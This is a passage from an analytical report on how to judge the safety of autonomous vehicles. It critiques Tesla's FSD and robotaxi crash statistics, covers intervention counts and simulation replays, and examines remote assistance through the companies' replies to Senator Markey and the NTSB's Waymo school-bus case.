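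Tesla makes the same point when it defends Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to European regulators. Its *Article 39* evidence dashboard attributes FSD's low collision rates to several things working together, including the driver's ability to take over. Tesla objects there to judging the product on its manoeuvres alone and describes technology meant to "augment, rather than replace, human oversight". This is a reasonable defence of a level 2 system, but it undercuts Moravy's Senate testimony, which used the supervised record to show what cars could do without a driver.

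### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

In November 2025 Tesla published its most detailed safety figures so far. The company claimed that North American owners using FSD drive about 5 million miles between major collisions (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Its headline was "7x fewer major collisions".

Tesla uses different criteria for a major collision when it compares its own cars with the "U.S. average". For its own cars, it mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or another single-use safety device. For the U.S. average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, which Tesla argues is the closest match in government data. But a car can need a tow after a crash too mild to set off its airbags, and such a crash raises the U.S. average without raising Tesla's rate.

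Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the last five seconds before it. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel of a drifting car, struggles to straighten it, and hits a barrier eight seconds later, the crash belongs in the federal data but not in Tesla's figure. Some drivers in the takeover experiments needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, so the five-second window could miss crashes that follow a takeover. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data.

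The choice of comparison cars makes an even larger difference. The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. In Tesla's figures, cars using FSD went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, 5.9 times the 1.5 million for the average car. But Teslas with modern safety features went about 5 million miles between major collisions when people drove them manually. Koopman therefore concludes that Tesla could claim at most a 1.8-fold increase in miles between major collisions from switching FSD on.

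Tesla calls the comparison within its fleet the most direct one, and says that the national average only reinforces the conclusion. In the European dashboard, cars using FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with the same kind of safety features. The reduction was smallest on local streets, where a robotaxi has to pick people up.

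Separating the types of road was a good decision. In 2025, 63 percent of FSD's North American miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent for manually driven Teslas. Tesla estimates that the average car's crash rate is about three times as high on other roads as on highways. FSD would therefore have about 16 percent fewer crashes per mile even if it were no safer on either type of road.

But driving conditions can still differ on roads of the same type. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. A cautious owner might use FSD on a dry afternoon and drive by hand in a downpour, so the miles in the rain would count towards the manual record. Tesla says that its results are "observational associations" and not estimates of what FSD causes, but on its public page it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

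The figures also reveal little about how much the driver contributed. As evidence that drivers pay attention, Tesla reports that only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. But the insurers' institute found that Tesla owners could avoid warnings without paying much attention. In another test, Tesla's engineering drivers in Europe checked a mirror, window or screen before more than 90 percent of lane changes, but they were employees, and up to a tenth of the time they made none of those checks.

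Tesla also reports that its engineering fleet in Europe drove 793,000 miles with no collisions "due to" FSD's performance. If there are no crashes in *N* miles, the true rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence, which here means below roughly 3.8 per million miles. Even that limit applies only to the car and a trained driver together.

For Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, 11 outside traffic-safety researchers reviewed the method behind Tesla's self-published safety figures, and 10 called the result misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla had also given the figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

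Koopman thinks that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving by hand, and that Tesla's report provides no useful evidence either way. His view of the report seems slightly too strong for the comparison within Tesla's fleet, which at least uses similar cars and the same sensors. That comparison gives some reason to think that owners who use FSD, where they choose to use it, don't crash more than other Tesla drivers, but almost no reason to think the cars would be safe without those owners supervising.

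### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. The monitor had a safety driver's job without a steering wheel or pedals in front of them.

Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported Robotaxi crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. By February 2026 the total was 14 in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The electric-car site Electrek calculated that this was nearly four times the crash rate Tesla gives for human drivers (cited in Fortune, 2026).

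That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because the 14 include trivial bumps, such as backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph. In the insurers' institute study, only 22 percent of the federal reports on automated vehicles described a crash that a reasonable person would report to the police. At that share, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or one every 260,000 miles, close to the human rate in that study. This is a crude estimate from very few crashes, and outsiders can't easily improve on it. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) notes that Tesla redacts every account of what happened, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro describe their crashes in detail. Tesla also took five months to update one report to say that the crash had put someone in hospital.

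Electrek stresses that a monitor was aboard for every counted mile, and considers the crash rate more damning for that reason. This is right if the monitors prevented more crashes than they caused, because the cars would then have crashed more often without them, though nobody outside Tesla can tell how much more often.

Tesla withdrew the monitors in stages, first moving them to cars that followed the robotaxis, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik*. On 22 January 2026 it began counting miles driven with no safety employee aboard. It seems to have paused those rides about a week later, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). The rides later resumed, and the total had passed 380,000 miles by late July. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) attributes the faster growth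 in mileage after that to the removal of monitors from most of the service outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules still require one.

The miles without a monitor are much better evidence about the machine. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises Tesla's report on the first 3.1 million, up to 18 October:

| Outcome | Tesla's count | Tesla's estimate for human drivers |
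|---|---|---|
| People injured | 0 | 9.1 injury crashes |
| Airbags deployed | 0 | 4.1 crashes |
| Pedestrians or cyclists hit | 0 | 0.52 crashes |

The last row is weak evidence, because a fleet that hit pedestrians and cyclists as often as human drivers do would still have about a six in ten chance of hitting none over this distance. The airbag row is stronger evidence. If Tesla's estimate is right, a fleet with the human rate would have only about a one in 60 chance of covering the distance without an airbag deployment.

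The top row looks stronger still, but Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle threw an SUV onto a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital. Few people would blame the robotaxi, but Waymo's injury figures include crashes regardless of fault. Tesla's comparison is fair only if the human estimate also leaves out such crashes.

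Tesla's report includes crashes in which a remote employee was helping or had taken control. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) describes five collisions after such a takeover, some with a monitor still aboard. The report excludes test vehicles and all miles driven with monitors aboard. In December Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles, but UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* says the company didn't specify how many were supervised. Until it does, the 10 million figure is less informative than the 3.1 million.

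### The Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. By mid-November, federal data listed eight Cybercab crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) compares that total with the two months since the launch, but the total includes crashes from two kinds of operation.

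AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that four of the eight crashes involved the Austin robotaxi fleet, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In two of these, another vehicle hit a stopped Cybercab. In a third, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, crossed a pavement and dropped off a kerb. The fourth, in August, involved a water-filled pothole and a Cybercab with a monitor aboard.

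The other four crashes involved prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers, and included both of the crashes with injuries and one at 53 mph. Three of the four happened on highways, while none of the 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxi service was for a highway crash. Tesla sends supervised cars to harder places, so differences in crashes with and without a supervisor mostly reflect differences in the roads and don't show that test drivers made the cars more dangerous.

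NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), an inquiry dated the day the service began, examines how Tesla certified that a car without pedals or mirrors meets federal safety standards. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and does not address these crashes. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had not sought an exemption. Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, sees no reasonable reading of the standards that the Cybercab could satisfy, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Even if Tesla prevails, the result won't show how well the software drives. In October TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reported that NHTSA was also looking into complaints of robotaxis speeding near schools, none of which involved a collision or an injury.

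### Counting interventions

A developer needs an estimate of *a* before it removes the safety driver. The obvious place to start is the occasions when the driver took over.

For years California required companies testing there to report these "disengagements" annually, and journalists used the reports to rank the companies. The rankings were close to meaningless. One company might test at busy junctions and tell its drivers to step in at the first doubt, while another tests in a quiet suburb. The first could report ten times as many disengagements per mile even if its software were better. Publishing the count also gives managers a reason to discourage interventions, which is dangerous.

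A company can also do most of its driving elsewhere. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla had logged 562 test miles in California since 2016, while Waymo logged more than 13 million before getting its commercial driverless permit there.

The intervention count is more useful inside a company, because engineers can keep the routes and the drivers' instructions the same from one software version to the next. Even then, the count may fall because the vehicle is making fewer mistakes or because the drivers have stopped noticing them.

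The larger difficulty is that most interventions don't prevent a crash. Fortune (2025) cited crowd-sourced data in which FSD users recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles, or roughly 2,900 per million miles. Tesla's supervised cars have about 0.2 major collisions per million miles. If one in 1,000 of those disengagements prevented a major collision, the cars would have had about 3.1 per million miles without their drivers, 16 times the supervised rate. If one in 100,000 did, the rate would have been about 0.23, and the drivers would have made little difference. Neither the crowd-sourced data nor Tesla's collision figures show how many disengagements prevented a major collision.

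### Replaying them in simulation

To find out which interventions mattered, developers replay them. They take the recording from just before the safety driver acted, put the software back in control in a simulator, and let the scene run on as if nobody had touched the brake. Each replay gives a chance, *p*, that a crash would have followed. Adding these up gives an estimate for the machine alone:

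crashes without the driver = crashes the machine had anyway + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Waymo published an analysis of this kind in 2020, covering 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. Its cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted 29 more if the safety drivers had not intervened. On those figures, the drivers' catch rate was about 62 percent of the 47 expected contacts, but most of these were minor, and the rate for serious crashes could be quite different.

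The simulation's weak point is its assumptions about other road users. Once the simulated car does something the real car didn't, the recording no longer shows how other people would have reacted, so the engineers have to model them. In an invented example, a fleet covers a million miles with one real crash and 500 interventions. In simulation, 480 of the interventions turn out to have been harmless, and each of the other 20 has a 10 percent chance of a crash. The estimate is 1 + 2 = 3 crashes, below a human rate of 4. If the engineers instead assume that other drivers brake half a second later, and this raises the chance to 30 percent, the estimate becomes 1 + 6 = 7, above the human rate. A reviewer should therefore ask to see results under several assumptions about other people, preferably chosen before the company saw the results.

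Replay also begins with interventions, so it misses the mistakes that nobody caught and that did no harm. A car might run a red light at an empty junction while its safety driver looks the other way. Engineers can search the recordings for such mistakes, but only if they know what to look for.

Tesla hopes the size of its fleet will help here. In April 2026, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company relied mainly on customers, who had driven nearly 10 billion miles on FSD, alongside a dedicated test fleet, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). That many miles will include rare situations that a small test fleet might never meet. But customers also take over because they are late or want a different lane, and Tesla would have to separate those takeovers from the ones prompted by danger. The 10 billion miles are a very good source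 of test cases, but they don't prove that the car passes them.

### Test tracks and gradual expansion

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on public roads, so developers stage them on closed tracks. They can send a dummy out from behind a parked van. They can also cover a camera with mud or cut power to a computer, and check that the car reaches a minimal risk condition without human help. This check matters a great deal before the safety driver leaves, because until then a person has been handling such faults.

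Track tests cover only what their designers thought of. If a team assumes that people cross at crosswalks, it may put all its dummies there, and the software can pass every test while relying on the same assumption. Repeating the tests doesn't fix this. Tesla's dashboard reports more than 230,000 structured tests on fixed routes in six European cities, without a safety-critical event. These results are reassuring about the roundabouts and crossings on those routes, but more runs on the same routes add little evidence about how the software would perform in another city.

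Because none of these methods is complete, companies remove the driver in a small area first and expand from there. Hyundai-backed Motional offered rides through Uber in Las Vegas from March 2026 with a person behind the wheel. On 2 December, Motional and Uber began sending some customers cars with no one in the driver's seat. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that these cars stay within the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and certain shopping and entertainment areas. This limits the situations the software has to handle, and Motional's safety drivers have had nine months to find out what goes wrong there. But justifying the change requires an estimate of what the cars would have done in those months without the drivers, and neither the small service area nor the staff on call for passengers provides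 one.

Motional's chief executive said the company would expand first where riders want to go. That makes commercial sense, but those places may also be the hardest to drive in. Each expansion adds situations that the previous one didn't include, as Waymo found when it moved from city streets to freeways. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower, a company needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. A new kind of road or a major software update partly restarts that count.

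Preparation can also make the early steps unrepresentative. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that staff worked long hours before public displays of the technology, mapping routes and training the software on particular hazards. They said the company couldn't do this on a broad scale. If they are right, a good record in the first few neighbourhoods is weaker evidence of safety in a city without the same preparation.

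A company can scale back driverless operation even when there hasn't been a crash. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, was concerned about prototype parts in the truck and asked for one. Aurora maintained that the truck was safe without the observer and that its software still did all the driving.

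The observer makes the record harder to interpret even if Aurora was right. Someone who never touches the controls has no effect on the crash rate, so miles with them aboard are as informative as miles with an empty cab. But an observer who would brake only to save a life could go years without acting and then prevent the kind of crash that matters most to the safety case. Before counting those miles as driverless, a company should show from its logs that the observer never intervened, or replay every intervention.

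## Remote assistance: does safety depend on the person at the other end?

When a company removes the driver from a vehicle, it usually keeps remote assistants to respond when the vehicle requests help. A safety case could ignore these assistants if the vehicle would be just as safe when nobody responded, and the companies claim roughly that it would be. Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if a remote assistant never replies. Markey had sent questions about remote staff to seven companies in February 2026, and his office published all seven replies.

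### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van that is blocking its lane. Going by Waymo's letter to Markey, the exchange would run roughly like this:

1. The car's software sends a question because the situation is ambiguous. It may do so even if it could confidently carry on alone.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that kind of request.
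3. The car stays in control while it waits, and keeps working on the problem. Most of the time it finds an answer before the assistant does.
4. If it doesn't, the assistant studies the scene and replies, perhaps by suggesting a path round the van.
5. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. Waymo logs the exchange, and the assistant returns to a pool to wait for the next car.

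The check in step 5 can work well. In a video that Waymo published, a car received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. The car moved once the road was clear.

How much the assistant decides depends on the question. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) studied operations centres for the research organisation MITRE. Their paper, *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, distinguishes between approving a plan that the vehicle proposes and giving the vehicle new input, such as drawing a route round the van or telling it what an object is. Remote staff can also start the exchange, for instance by ordering a vehicle to stop. But someone must first notice that the vehicle needs to stop, which is difficult if nobody is watching it.

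Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The assistants respond to requests rather than monitoring particular cars, so they know nothing about the scene beforehand. Rudin and colleagues call this a queue-based system. The alternative is to give each assistant a fixed set of vehicles to follow, which takes more staff but lets the assistant know something about the scene before a question arrives.

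Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. The person takes much longer to respond. Waymo's letter gives the average time from question to answer as "a matter of seconds". At 25 mph, a car covers about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds and 56 metres in five seconds. A moving car may therefore have already left the place the answer describes, mostly because people need time to look and think.

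### What seven companies told Senator Markey

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the companies' replies, with some figures that they supplied later:

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140; 500 at worst | Michigan |
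| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, direct the car to stop | 300 to the staff, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, drive remotely at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150; 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | 333 at worst | United States |

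Markey's office treats the variation in delays as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds can hardly matter for a car that is stopped and waiting.

None of the seven companies would say how often their staff intervene. May Mobility argued that companies count differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and added that the raw number of requests shows little about the software because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That point has some merit, since some of Waymo's requests are only for an assistant to check whether the cabin is clean, which has nothing to do with the car's driving. But Markey had also asked what proportion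 of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. No company answered, though that figure would have addressed much of the objection.

Motional came closest. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, and the share has since fallen to about 6 percent. This suggests its cars now handle parked vehicles and similar obstacles better on their own, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

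Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often its cars request help either. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each request took 30 seconds and they did nothing else, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every three miles that Waymo's cars drive. They could also be answering one every hundred miles and spending most of their time on other tasks or waiting for busy periods.

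Markey also asked about every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Only Motional said plainly that there had been none, and its cars typically ran with a person on board at the time. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Aurora repeated that its assistants only give advice. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to the federal crash reports, which don't cover near misses, and Nuro reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles without discussing what its assistants had done.

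The replies contain more detail about working conditions, which vary considerably. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies keep phones away from the desks. Long shifts may affect safety less for assistants who wait for alerts than for safety drivers, who need to pay constant attention, but nobody has published error rates that would show this.

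Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote workforce and need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the more complex emergencies for a team in the United States. The concern is reasonable, since a person who has never driven in Texas may not know its rules on school buses, but the assistant in the best-documented case of a wrong answer was in Michigan.

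### Is advice safety-critical?

The industry bases its position on guidance that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published in 2023. According to Interiano's summary, a remote assistant cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task, and the automated system remains responsible for every manoeuvre. Waymo and Aurora both say they follow this guidance, and an outside auditor has agreed that Waymo does.

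Under this definition, the software does all the driving, but a bad answer from the remote assistant may still cause harm. Similarly, a pharmacist who misreads a label to a nurse over the phone may harm the patient without giving the injection.

The companies are not entirely consistent about the claim. Motional denies that its remote assistance is a "failsafe". But Waymo, in its letter, calls contact with an assistant "a helpful safety redundancy", and Tesla told Markey that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". If Waymo and Tesla are right, removing the staff would make their vehicles less safe, and a safety case that left the staff out would be incomplete.

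Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the industry wants to rely on remote assistants for safety decisions while treating their work as harmless advice. He lists what an assistant might have to decide: what an unusual traffic light means, whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, whether the car may cross into the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. Someone who gets these wrong can kill a pedestrian, whether or not they are steering the car, so he focuses on whether the remote person's decision can harm road users. He also worries that once companies class the work as advice, competition will push them towards cheap, poorly trained staff who work against a timer. The letters give some support to his worry about time pressure. Waymo measures its assistants on "correctness and handling time", and Motional tracks how long they take to connect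 and resolve a request. Measuring speed is sensible when a car is blocking a road, and both companies also look at whether the assistant got the job done, but an assistant who feels hurried may check the scene less carefully.

Koopman (2025) goes further in a later essay, *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. For current systems, he would call any remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle "driving", and he suggests that anyone whose input directly causes a mishap is in some sense a driver. This seems too broad, since few people would say that a road worker who causes a crash by waving a car into the path of a lorry was driving. A safety case needs his narrower test of whether the person's decision can cause harm, and an assistant can meet that test without counting as a driver.

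MITRE's recommendation is easier to apply because it avoids the argument about names. Rudin and colleagues, whose work drew on time and expertise from companies in the industry, want companies to develop, test and operate remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. They say companies set up remote assistance centres to keep trips running on time, but early versions can also affect safety. They expect this effect to diminish as the driving software improves. Under this recommendation, a company can still claim that its assistants are irrelevant to safety if it has tested that claim.

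Those tests would have to cover three ways the arrangement can fail. The vehicle may not send a request for help when it needs it, it may be in danger or in the way while it waits, or the remote assistant's answer may be wrong.

### When the vehicle doesn't ask

An autonomous vehicle's software can assign full confidence to a wrong interpretation of a scene. Koopman regards this as the characteristic weakness of machine learning, and thinks many robotaxi incidents happened because the car did not detect that it needed help. He gives the example of cars from two companies that drove into freshly poured concrete because the markings around it didn't look enough like those in their training data. A remote assistant who only responds to requests could not have helped either car.

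Waymo says in its letter that its cars' requests for remote assistance aren't designed to help avoid collisions, which the car must do alone. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, helped by calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Alerting remote staff isn't enough if the car acts before they can reply. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath. The car alerted the company's operations centre, but its software had misjudged the crash and immediately began to pull over, dragging her. Koopman notes that the remote staff had no chance to intervene. Someone looking at the camera images might have told the car to stay where it was, but he adds that they might also have missed the pedestrian and approved the move.

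In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because, since September, some of its cars had stopped correctly for school buses but set off again too soon. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to an update that changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. The software includes features that keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way and moved the car to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions.

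The filing doesn't mention remote assistants, so it's unclear whether any of these cars contacted one first. But if the software has calculated that the car should move, there is no obvious reason for it to contact one.

Companies can reduce the risk by making their vehicles request help more often, but they will then need more assistants and their passengers will wait longer. Suppose a car requests help whenever its confidence in reading a signal is below 95 percent. If the company lowers the threshold to 80 percent, the car will make fewer requests but will act alone more often when its reading is doubtful. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen considerably as the software has improved. A lower threshold could also reduce requests, and only someone with access to the software could tell which was the cause. Koopman warns that counting requests harms safety if it pressures engineers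 to minimise them. He wants companies to ask for help when the risk calls for it, "even if that makes efficiency metrics look worse". This is a good reason not to rank companies by how often they ask, although a reviewer with access to the details would still want the number.

### When waiting is dangerous

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can remain safe without a reply. Aurora's trucks would pull off the freeway, Zoox's robotaxis can pull over by themselves, and Motional's are designed to come to a controlled stop if the connection fails. Rudin and colleagues report developers' claim that their vehicles are at a complete stop throughout the exchange, but point out that this can't always be safe, since a lorry that brakes suddenly at highway speed to request help may cause a crash.

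Stopping for remote help doesn't seem to be universal practice either. Waymo's letter describes cars that keep making driving decisions while they wait, and Motional's cars sometimes request help while moving very slowly.

Even where stopping is safe for one car, it can be a problem when many cars stop at once. In *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, Lung and Carlson (2026) report that Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic during a major power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 because the loss of the traffic lights confused them. Lung and Carlson don't describe what the remote staff did, so the episode isn't evidence that the control room was overwhelmed.

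Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 300 cars stop at dark junctions within the same minute. If each needs a minute of an assistant's time and 35 assistants are free, the last car gets its answer after about nine minutes. If it then reaches another dark junction, it joins the back of the queue again. An average of one assistant per 43 vehicles offers little reassurance in a power cut, because the cars' requests all have the same cause and arrive together. Koopman therefore wants companies to be able to increase their remote staff quickly in a power cut or an earthquake. He notes that dozens or hundreds of stationary robotaxis could obstruct the emergency services just when a city needs them most.

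A single car can do that too. Early one Sunday in 2026, after a gunman attacked people in Austin, Texas, a Waymo picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what happened next from a bystander's video. Someone shouted at the car to go. About 30 seconds in, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to reach Waymo's staff. He got in about 30 seconds later and took nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a parking garage.

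Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes, which is quick compared with most breakdowns. The ambulance took another route, and the police said there were no serious consequences. Waymo's procedure for emergency responders worked because a police officer was free to drive the robotaxi during a mass shooting. Waymo's staff could talk to him, but by design they couldn't drive the car out of the way themselves.

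Waymo's remote assistants have one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can make it creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive its cars remotely. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort, meant for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A remote operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. The software also checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle before accepting commands.

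That would have suited the situation with the blocked ambulance in Austin, but a remote driver can also cause a collision. Tesla hasn't published its delay, so suppose it is 200 milliseconds each way. The operator sees an obstacle 200 milliseconds late, takes a second to react, and the command to brake takes another 200 milliseconds to arrive. At 10 mph, the car travels about 6 metres before it begins to slow down, compared with 4.5 metres if someone with the same reaction time were in the driver's seat. The low speed limit reduces the harm from most mistakes, since a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph, but that is still enough to injure a pedestrian.

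Tesla has reported to NHTSA the five collisions that UA.News described, in which a remote employee had taken control. NHTSA's data are a better source than a news story, but they were never meant to measure how safe remote driving is, and they leave out the times an operator moved a car without hitting anything. Five collisions would be one in every ten attempts if Tesla's staff had taken control 50 times, but one in a thousand if they had done so 5,000 times, in which case the arrangement may be a good one. Tesla did not answer Markey's question about how often its staff step in.

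The count could also be too low, because the reports don't reliably show whether remote staff were involved. Checking the five collisions would mean reading each report's account of the crash and establishing who was controlling the car at impact, how fast it was going, and whether the remote driver had caused the problem or was trying to get the car out of it.

Koopman doubts that remote driving can work in most places, but suggests it might be viable in small, carefully chosen areas with very reliable connections and low speeds. He estimates that even a driver in the car may need 45 seconds or a minute to take over in a chaotic situation. A remote driver also has to rely on video, which is poorer at night, and can't feel the car move. He therefore expects people who join partway through a trip to help mainly after the vehicle has made itself stable.

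### When the answer is wrong

Koopman, relying on a Forbes article, reports that a Waymo car drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider crossing on green fell and slid, probably in reaction to the car, and no injuries were reported. In his later essay, Koopman writes that the assistant's mistake was to tell the car that the light was green.

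The fullest public record of a wrong answer is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between them, and Texas law required traffic both ways to stop.

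An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle passed, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

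The robotaxi stopped when the traffic around it didn't, and it sent its remote assistant the right question. The assistant's wrong answer then made it break the law. In the formula for a backup's value, mistakes like this count as harm caused by the backup, because the car was already doing the right thing. The car might well have stayed where it was if the assistant had answered "Yes" or if there had been no assistant, although nobody can be certain of the second case.

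Markey's office argues that the case also casts doubt on the promise that a vehicle will refuse unsafe advice, and asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether the images arrived late. A delay seems unlikely to have caused the error. The bus had been standing there while four vehicles went by, so a few hundred milliseconds would hardly have mattered.

A better explanation may be that the car can check only some of the assistant's answers. If the assistant suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. But if the car asks whether a bus has its signals on because it can't tell from its sensors, it has little basis for overruling the reply. The road ahead of the Waymo may have been clear when it moved off, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the assistant answered "No" or why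 the car acted on it.

That account is preliminary and names no probable cause. When the board opened its investigation in January 2026, it said the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On that schedule, the final report would come in early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, allows for up to two years. The investigation also covers other incidents in Austin. A Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route two days after the East Oltorf Street incident, and the board is looking into another case from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports.

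All three happened after Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The update addressed the software's tendency to move off to avoid being in the way, and couldn't have prevented a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. NHTSA will have to establish how many of the later incidents began with the software and how many with a person, because the two kinds need different remedies.

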